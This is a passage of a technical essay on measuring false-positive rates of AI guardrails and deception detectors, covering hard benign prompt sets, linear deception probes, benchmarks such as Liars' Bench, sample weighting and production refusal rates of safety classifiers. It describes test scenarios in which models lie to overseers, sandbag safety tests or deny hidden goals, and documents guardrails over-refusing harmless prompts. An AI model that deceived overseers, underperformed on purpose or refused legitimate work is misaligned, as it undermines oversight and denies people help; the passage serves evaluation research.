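| Internal program | 50 of 61 | 38 of 884 | 4.3% | 56.8% |

Fifteen more false positives and one more false negative lowered precision by 12 percentage points. If half of the responses had been harmful, the same change in error rates would have lowered precision only from 97% to 95%. A difference between guardrails that operators would notice immediately can therefore look small on a balanced benchmark.

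Some developers don't report false positives. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed six published defences and found a usable false-positive rate for only three, each measured under different conditions.

### Why hard benign sets are useful

Prompts like those in XSTest are probably rare in most services, so a high FPR on them may hardly change the overall rate. Suppose 0.5% of harmless prompts ask how to treat an overdose, and a guardrail blocks 60% of them. This adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall FPR, but most of these prompts go unanswered, and some of the people asking need an answer urgently. Nurses, journalists and security staff may be blocked every day because their work involves dangerous subjects, and hard benign sets measure how often a guardrail blocks prompts like theirs.

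Testing only on ordinary prompts can miss this failure. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences under which a language model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions on average. On XSTest, they raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to about 20.6% and 28.3%. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about email detectors, which may look strong when tested only on attacks and ordinary text but still block realistic harmless messages that contain suspicious words. A moderate FPR can also stop a much larger share of an agent's tasks, because a single false alarm is enough to stop a task. ProtectAI v2's FPR of 30.1% on tool outputs would have stopped 69.1% of the agents' tasks.

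Success on one hard set doesn't show that a guardrail handles all difficult requests well. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity. The main detectors blocked few harmless requests on one benchmark, but they blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. After recalibration, they still blocked between 9 and 18 of 70. The paper presents this as evidence that the detectors fail on particular uses, and says that such sets don't estimate false-blocking rates in natural traffic.

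Hard sets of benign prompts are useful for finding a weakness, comparing guardrails on it and checking whether a new version has fixed it. To estimate how many users a guardrail will wrongly block, an operator needs a sample of the service's own traffic, labelled under the operator's policy.

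## Honest examples in tests of deception detectors

A deception detector scores whether a language model is being deceptive, using the model's text or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). In a test of the detector, deceptive responses are the positives and honest responses are the negatives. These labels are hard to check because they depend on what the model believes.

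Many of these detectors are linear probes, classifiers that flag a response when a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds a threshold.

### Thresholds set on ordinary chat

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on short factual statements in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Each statement appeared twice as the model's response, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The probe was trained to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations. The training data left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished statement was true.

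Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In other scenarios, the model deliberately does badly on a safety test or plays a character with a motive to lie. The same scenarios also produce honest responses. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUC was above 0.96 on sets such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

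The threshold was chosen to flag 1% of a different set of negatives, ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At that threshold, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. The AUC therefore measures how well the probe separates deceptive responses from honest answers in the deceptive scenarios, while the 1% false positive rate applies to ordinary chat.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The code used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded, when it should have averaged the token scores in each response and used the score that 1% of responses exceeded. After they corrected this, sensitivity on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since sensitivity fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, so the original had flagged more than 1% of the chat responses.

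Even a correctly set threshold guarantees a 1% FPR only on negatives like those used to set it. Suppose the scores of ordinary chat responses follow a bell curve, with the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If honest answers during role play score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, the FPR on them is 9%. If they score two standard deviations higher, it is 37%. Such a shift is plausible because the probe learned to separate an honest instruction from a dishonest one, and a prompt about lying or playing a character may affect the activations in a similar way to the dishonest instruction.

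Natarajan and colleagues found false positives of this kind when they retrained the probe for another model, Gemma 2 9B. The probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation.

Some test sets have too few honest responses to rule out a substantial false positive rate. Natarajan and colleagues' version of AI Liar, for example, has only 27. Even if a probe flagged none of them, its false positive rate on such responses could be about 10%.

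### Liars' Bench

The same probe can look excellent or useless depending on the test set. Natarajan and colleagues' version had AUCs from 0.374 to 0.984 on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, with an average of 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, no better than guessing. (Part of the drop from the original result may come from using a smaller model.)

Three of the ten sets came from *Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025 to cover several kinds of lie. In some of its settings, a prompt leads the model to lie:

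- In Instructed Deception, the prompt tells the model to be deceptive.
- In Convincing Game, the model tries to convince the user of something.
- In Harm Pressure, a dangerous question comes with a reason not to help. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is phrased harmlessly.

In other cases, training produces the behaviour. The Soft Trigger models do badly on reading questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. The Gender Secret models tailor their answers to a user of one fixed gender but deny knowing the user's gender.

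The honest answers also vary with the setting. An honest answer under Harm Pressure is a correct answer to a dangerous question, while an honest answer in Instructed Deception may not involve danger. A detector could therefore have very different false positive rates in the two settings even if it caught the same share of lies in both.

Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar's group found near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, both for probes and for a detector that uses the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%.

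A detector with a badly placed threshold can have a balanced accuracy near 50% and still score lies above honest answers fairly often. Cooney and colleagues trained their own models to hide beliefs and retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe for each one. The probes had a median balanced accuracy of 52% and a median AUC of 0.75. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC could reach a balanced accuracy of 68% with the best threshold. The 1% threshold from ordinary chat apparently suited these responses poorly.

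Wrong labels may explain some of the other failures. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the Harm Pressure answers of Llama 3.3 70B. The checker's labels differed from 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lying labels. If the checker were always right, a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 66%, an FPR of 13% and a balanced accuracy of 76.5%. The checker can also make mistakes, so this is only an illustration.

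It is unclear whether the trained models hold the beliefs they deny. On tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it, a Gender Secret model from *Liars' Bench* assumed the user was male 49% of the time. A model that believed the user was male might not show it in every answer, but if the model had only learned to produce certain answers, its denial might be honest.

### The dispute over labels

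Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have the reliably labelled examples needed to test a detector of it, and they raise three difficulties.

A model may give a false answer without trying to deceive anyone. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably only learned to answer wrongly when it sees that name.

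Role play is also ambiguous, because an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which a secret service agent has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini replied with a false assurance, but it also described the agent's posture and expression, as if it were writing a story.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim. They conclude that Gemini's beliefs had probably changed, in which case its false statement was sincere.

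The same responses can count as positives or negatives, depending on how these disputes are settled. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 clear lies, 2 of 100 clearly honest answers and 80 of 100 lies told in role play. If the role-play responses count as deceptive, the detector's sensitivity is 85% and its false positive rate is 2%. If they count as honest, its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 41%.

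The strongest reply is to label statements that the model believes are false, instead of labelling intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts this way in *Telling FIBS*. In most of them, a statement is false because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so labelling it doesn't require guessing the model's motives. Many end with a question such as whether the model answered accurately. "Yes" is honest if the answer was accurate and a lie if it wasn't, so the word alone doesn't reveal the label. Using another language model as the judge, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

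They also tested cases where you can't tell from the transcript whether the model is lying. Two models, each trained to have a hidden goal, denied having a goal that only one of them had. Their best probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

A probe could succeed on this pair by detecting some other difference between the two models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' other comparison, between transcripts about a model's true hidden goal and transcripts about other goals, reduces this worry. The AUC there was as high as 0.997. The probe could be using the topic as a cue in that comparison, but topic couldn't explain the first result.

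Smith and colleagues had thought labelling falsehoods promising, but they warned that reflexes, role play and changed beliefs make it hard to identify knowing falsehoods too. Hollinsworth and colleagues' reply works best where the transcript establishes the facts. It doesn't cover statements that are true but misleading, and it leaves open whether a model that states a falsehood is trying to deceive anyone.

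### The same lies against different honest answers

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, kept the lies fixed and changed the honest answers. They gave models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They settled the role-play question by definition: a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

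In one test, the honest answers came after the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the false answers came after a persona prompt. A probe could classify every answer correctly by recognising the prompt. In the other test, the researchers put the same honest answers after the persona prompt too. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the correct answer disobeys a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it.

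| Probe | Honest answers after assistant prompt | Honest answers after persona prompt | Correct answer disobeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play training | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

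Cooney and colleagues' probe reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The DolusChat probe was trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt. The two probes score nearly the same in the first column, but the DolusChat probe scores much higher when only the honest answers are changed. Its training may have helped, because the label could not be predicted from the prompt alone.

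The last column suggests the older probes partly detect disobedience. Models usually follow instructions and usually tell the truth, so a probe meant to detect lying can detect disobedience instead. An honest answer after a flat-earther prompt disobeys the prompt, which would raise the answer's deception score. The same effect may explain the AUC of 0.374 in Natarajan and colleagues' tests, where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. They suggest the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

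von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on examples in which the false answer obeys the instruction, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its 0.976 with the shared persona prompt is better evidence. But there are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe did almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, yet its AUC with the shared persona prompt was only 0.171.

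### Topic

A detector may respond to subjects that often come up in lies, such as fraud or secret goals. This resembles the label leakage in the drug-screening benchmarks. Testing the detector on honest answers to the same questions would reveal this problem.

Cooney and colleagues partly match the topic of the honest and deceptive examples. They ask a Gender Secret model whether it knows the user's gender, which it falsely denies, and whether it knows the user's age or hair colour, which it can honestly deny. The questions have the same form, but gender comes up only in the deceptive examples.

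A better design would use two models with different secrets and ask both about both secrets. Each model would lie about its own secret and honestly deny having the other's. Every topic and every model would then appear equally often among the lies and the honest answers, so neither the topic nor the model alone could predict the label.

### Instruction wording

If every lie follows an instruction to lie and every honest answer follows an instruction to be honest, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found evidence of this in Gemma 3 models. In one data set, between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not be lies, because the model had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had not.

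An AUC of 0.999 means that a threshold that flags 1% of the answers given under the honest instruction also flags at least roughly 90% of the correct answers given under the instruction to lie. Kumar notes that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive that failed, or just the prompt. If the goal is to detect false statements, the flagged correct answers are false positives.

In tests of deception detectors, the matched negatives are correct answers given under the same instruction as the lies. Testers should also include lies told without an instruction, so that neither the presence nor the absence of the instruction predicts the label. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a spontaneous deception dataset filtered to balance honest and deceptive responses. The researchers kept a separate unfiltered version to measure how often the model deceives,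 since filtering changes that rate.

### Who wrote the response

Researchers often insert a prewritten response and record the activations as the model processes it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) warns that these activations may differ from those of a model that is choosing to lie. If the model wrote the lies but not the honest answers, a probe may detect unfamiliar text instead of honesty.

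In the shared-persona test, the model wrote the false answers under the persona prompt, but it wrote the honest ones under the assistant prompt, and the researchers then moved them to the persona prompt. The honest answers were therefore less likely continuations of that prompt, which could account for some of the fall in AUC.

The cleanest negatives would be honest answers the model wrote under the same prompt as its lies, but a model that stays in character may produce few of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* instead elicited a truthful and a deceptive response from the same model and had another model check them. This worked for about 90% of the prompts, although the elicitation prompts could affect the responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues added responses from other sources to the families of examples that models had written themselves, so that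 authorship wouldn't reveal the label.

Testers could measure the effect of authorship alone by running the detector on honest answers from the model under test and on another model's honest answers to the same prompts, matched for length and style. If the detector flags the other model's answers more often at the same threshold, authorship is contributing to its false positives.

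## Estimating real-world error from a selected test set

A test set full of difficult negatives makes a classifier's false alarm rate look higher than it is in ordinary use. Testers can correct for this if they know how likely each negative was to be selected.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The correction counts each negative as one divided by its chance of selection. A prompt with a 1 in 4 chance of entering the test stands for four prompts: itself and three others that the draw left out. If p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of selection for negative i, and N is the number of negatives in the whole population, then

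estimated FPR = (1/N) × the sum of 1/p<sub>i</sub> over all flagged negatives

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose a service has received 100,000 harmless prompts, and a filter marks 2,000 of them as suspicious. Testers randomly draw 500 of the suspicious prompts and 500 of the other 98,000, then run a guardrail on all 1,000.

| | Suspicious prompts | Ordinary prompts |
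|---|---|---|
| Number in the population | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Number sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 1/4 | 1/196 |
| Weight of each prompt | 4 | 196 |
| Flagged in the sample | 100 | 1 |
| Estimated flags in the population | 400 | 196 |

The raw false positive rate is 101/1,000 = 10.1%. The weighted estimate is (400 + 196)/100,000 = 0.596%, so the raw figure is about 17 times too high. The estimate is the weighted average from the second section, with a rate of 20% for 2% of the negatives and 0.2% for the other 98%.

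The single flagged ordinary prompt contributes 196 of the 596 estimated flags, about a third. The estimate would be 0.4% if the guardrail had not flagged that prompt, and 0.792% if it had flagged a second ordinary prompt. One more flag among the suspicious prompts would add only 0.004 percentage points.

The one flagged ordinary prompt also accounts for most of the uncertainty. The standard error of the estimated number of flags is about 31 for the suspicious prompts and 195 for the ordinary ones. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the ordinary prompts account for about 98% of the total variance. With one flag in 500, the guardrail's true rate on ordinary prompts could be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%, which puts the overall FPR between about 0.4% and 1.5%.

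The best split of the 1,000 prompts, about 155 suspicious and 845 ordinary, would lower the standard error of the FPR only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.16 percentage points. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.24 points, so sampling extra suspicious prompts doesn't improve the overall estimate much. It does make the rate on suspicious prompts far more precise. A plain random sample would contain only about 20 of them, giving that rate a margin of error of about 18 points, compared with 3 with the current split.

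### Conditions for weighting

The weighted estimate is unbiased only if testers know each prompt's chance of being selected, that chance was above zero for every harmless prompt, and the labels are correct.

If the testers had sampled only suspicious prompts, they would not know how often the guardrail flags the other 98,000. The overall FPR could be anywhere from 0.4%, if the guardrail flagged none of them, to 98.4%, if it flagged them all. A set of extracted false positives has the same gap, because it excludes everything the detector left unmarked. The gap doesn't matter for the second stage of a two-stage system, which only classifies marked candidates, but it does matter for a guardrail that screens every prompt.

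Weighting also multiplies label errors. If reviewers mislabelled the flagged ordinary prompt and it was really a harmful request, the guardrail was right and the estimate should be 0.4%. Testers should therefore recheck any flagged prompt with a large weight, including those labelled harmful, since some may be harmless. In real traffic, testers also won't know N, the number of harmless prompts, but they can estimate it by adding up the weights of the sampled prompts that reviewers label harmless.

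Hand-written prompts usually have no selection chances, because nobody drew them from a list of real prompts. For example, someone who writes a question about "killing" a computer process hasn't sampled it from a service's traffic. A language model does assign a probability to each synthetic prompt it generates, but this is the chance that the model writes the prompt, not how often users send prompts like it, which is what testers need to know. Filters then change the chances again, as when OR-Bench kept only the prompts that several chat models refused.

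Choosing samples by hand from real material can also fail. The Michigan radiologist always picked the densest area on each film, so a slightly less dense area nearby had little or no chance of being chosen, and weighting the chosen samples can't make up for its absence.

Testers can still weight whole categories, as in the earlier example of a service where 2% of the harmless traffic resembled XSTest. That calculation assumes that XSTest's prompts are as hard as real prompts that use alarming words innocently, but XSTest's are probably harder. Testers could estimate the difference by labelling a few hundred real prompts of that kind.

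### Error rates on live traffic

Companies that run AI services can avoid most of this estimation by measuring their guardrails on real traffic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two such measurements.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for information about chemical weapons. Language models generated the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. The researchers set the thresholds on OR-Bench and on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then tested the system on 5,000 randomly selected conversations from Claude.ai Free and Pro users. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, or about 19 more refusals.

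Anthropic notes that this increase in refusals was not statistically significant. It may still be real, though small, because the published error bars treat the two refusal rates separately. If both systems handled the same conversations and the classifiers only added refusals, the 19 extra refusals would put the true increase between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

False-positive rates also differ widely between users, which the average doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues report rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Other versions refused more often. An early prototype, designed to be as hard to bypass as possible, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an improved system with a different constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

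Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor in shadow deployment, which means that it judged real traffic without acting on its verdicts. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A caption in the paper refers instead to the first week after deployment.)

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, apparently counted per conversation, while the second is the share of single queries that the classifiers flagged. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation of eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag, so the difference in units could account for the whole drop. The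 systems also had different constitutions and guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues give a closer comparison, in which their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, making the drop about 32%. An intermediate system refused less than the final one, at 0.036%, but used about eight times as much compute.

A system's error rate on real conversations from one service doesn't necessarily predict its error rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so one refused almost twice as much as the other. Part of this gap may come from differences in the traffic each system received, since they guarded different Claude models in other tests.

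None of these production figures for the newer systems is strictly an FPR. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones, although Anthropic describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. Wrongly refused queries are a subset of all refused queries, so if nearly all queries are harmless, the FPR is at most about 0.05%.

Reviewers could estimate the FPR by labelling a random sample of the flags. Suppose a guardrail flags 600 of 100,000 prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewers label 200 of the flags and judge 180 to be harmless. About 540 ± 20 of the flags are then false, so the FPR is about 0.54% ± 0.02 points. This estimate is far more precise than the weighted sample's range of 0.4% to 1.5% because all the false positives are among the 600 flags, and reviewers label only flagged prompts. But every new guardrail needs new labels, whereas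 testers can reuse a labelled weighted sample for any number of guardrails. Labelling flags also doesn't show how many harmful prompts the guardrail missed.

Anthropic made both measurements by running classifiers that it does not release on private conversations. Outsiders can't sample those conversations themselves, count the flags or check whether the flagged queries were harmless. They can only send their own prompts, and the results depend on which prompts they send.

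Measured rates of fallback and refusal for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, varied widely with the test set. When its classifiers flag a request, the system refuses it or passes it to a weaker model. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports an early figure from Anthropic of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw fallbacks or refusals on about 8% of tasks in one general index, about 35% of tasks in a test of long projects, and nearly 100% of one company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

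Many of these blocks were intentional. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier on a more detailed constitution. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% after the update, but that figure doesn't show what share of harmless biology questions the system still blocks.

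In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) built test sets from selected cases in live traffic instead of measuring an error rate on all of it. They studied a guardrail sold by Sangfor, a security company. Sangfor and researchers from two Chinese universities ran a system that retrains the guardrail after staff confirm a new kind of failure. For each of six kinds, the researchers collected harmful cases that the guardrail had let through and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged. Where there were too few harmless cases, Sangfor's staff wrote more, deliberately making them close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

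| Test set | Harmless cases | Original guardrail's FPR | FPR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 399 | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role play | 643 | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The retraining clearly fixed most of these errors. But none of the four percentages estimates how often Sangfor's customers see a false alarm, because the test cases were selected from the guardrail's mistakes and nobody knows how likely each one was to be selected.

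The sets can't consist entirely of the deployed guardrail's mistakes either. A guardrail tested only on its own errors would have an F1 of 0. The version that preceded the role-play update had an F1 of 87.3% on the role-play set, so it must have classified many cases correctly. Some may be cases that staff wrote or that an earlier version got wrong.

Ming and colleagues published the test sets, so outsiders can check the labels and run other guardrails on them. But outsiders can't check how the researchers drew the cases from the traffic or how common such cases are there. The published counts also don't separate the harmless cases that staff wrote from those that customers sent. Some sets are small, including one on dangerous safety advice with only 56 harmless cases. Even if a guardrail flagged none of those 56, the upper bound on its FPR for similar cases would be about 5%.

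### An experiment to isolate the effect of selection

Most comparisons between test sets change something else along with the negatives, such as the positives, the labelling policy or the classifier. POPE and the tuberculosis test kept the positives fixed, but neither included an unselected series of real cases. A fuller experiment on guardrails could work like this:

1. Researchers choose several guardrails of different designs and freeze their weights and thresholds. This rules out retraining, which may explain part of the differences in the Michigan and Girona studies.
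2. They fix one set of harmful prompts for every test. Each guardrail's sensitivity then stays the same throughout, so any change in its AUC comes from the negatives.
3. They take one month of a service's traffic and make three selections from it. One is a random sample, one contains prompts that people pick as good tests, and one contains prompts that a separate program marks as suspicious.
4. They add a fourth selection, an unbroken series of prompts from the following month, to represent live use.
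5. Reviewers label all the prompts under one policy, in random order, without knowing where a prompt came from or what any guardrail made of it. The researchers drop the harmful ones from the negatives.
6. Every guardrail scores every prompt.

With 3,000 harmless prompts in each selection, the margin of error would be about ±0.4 percentage points for an FPR of 1% and ±1.4 points for an FPR of 20%. The real margins would be wider if some users sent many similar prompts, so the researchers should calculate them by resampling users rather than individual prompts.

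The result is a table with a row for each guardrail and a column for each source of negatives. If the extracted prompts raise every guardrail's FPR but leave the ranking the same, they are simply harder, and a buyer would choose the same guardrail from any column. If the ranking changes, the buyer's choice depends on how the testers found their negatives. Classifiers A and B from the second section would swap places.

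A second extraction program would show how much the choice of extractor affects the results. The researchers could base one program on the same language model as one of the guardrails and the other on an unrelated model. If that guardrail ranked lower on prompts from the program that shares its model, as language models did in Phang and colleagues' tests, the extractor would be penalising it for errors they have in common.

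The experiment could also test the weighting. The researchers would sample marked and unmarked prompts from the first month with known probabilities and calculate each guardrail's weighted FPR, which should match its FPR on the random sample within sampling error. Any remaining difference between the random sample and the following month would suggest that the traffic had changed.

People could also write a fifth set of harmless prompts from scratch, which would show whether writing prompts has a different effect from picking them. A mammography version would use regions chosen by a radiologist, regions chosen at random and regions marked by a detection program, all from the same films, plus a consecutive series of screening examinations. The same program should cut out all the regions, including those that contain masses.

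The main obstacle is access to a service's traffic, which only the company that runs the service has. That company often built one of the guardrails. It could let an independent group draw and label the samples on its premises.

### What a report should state

Medical researchers have guidelines for reporting the accuracy of a test, and AI developers could adapt them. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that studies of AI-based diagnosis should report. The researchers developed the list partly through a literature review and a survey of international experts. Those who follow it state early on what the test is for and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. Developers of a guardrail would say whose prompts it screens and whether a flag leads to a refusal, a weaker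 model or a human review.

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, much the same kind that the Michigan studies examined. It gives manufacturers non-binding recommendations on testing the software before they apply to sell it. Guardrail developers could use similar guidance.

In 1994, Nishikawa and colleagues asked researchers to report how they selected their cases. The table gives such a report for the invented test at the start of this section, with some details added.

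| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Screening prompts to a general chatbot, where a flag leads to a refusal |
| Source of the negatives | 100,000 harmless prompts from one month of the service's logs |
| Method of selection | The filter's name, version and threshold, then 500 random prompts from each group |
| Chances of selection | 1/4 for suspicious prompts and 1/196 for ordinary ones |
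| Labels | The policy, how often reviewers agreed, whether they saw the guardrail's verdicts, and how many ambiguous prompts they dropped |
| Threshold | Its value and the data used to set it |
| Unit of counting | Single prompts, not whole conversations |
| Results for each group | 100 of 500 suspicious prompts flagged and 1 of 500 ordinary prompts |
| Overall FPR | 0.596%, with a 95% range of about 0.4% to 1.5% |
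| Shared origins | Any model, author or data source common to the guardrail, the filter and the labels |
| Testers and access | Who ran the test, and which prompts, labels and programs outsiders can obtain |

If developers don't know how likely each prompt was to be selected, as is the case for most hand-written sets, they should say so and report the FPR for each kind of prompt instead of an overall rate.
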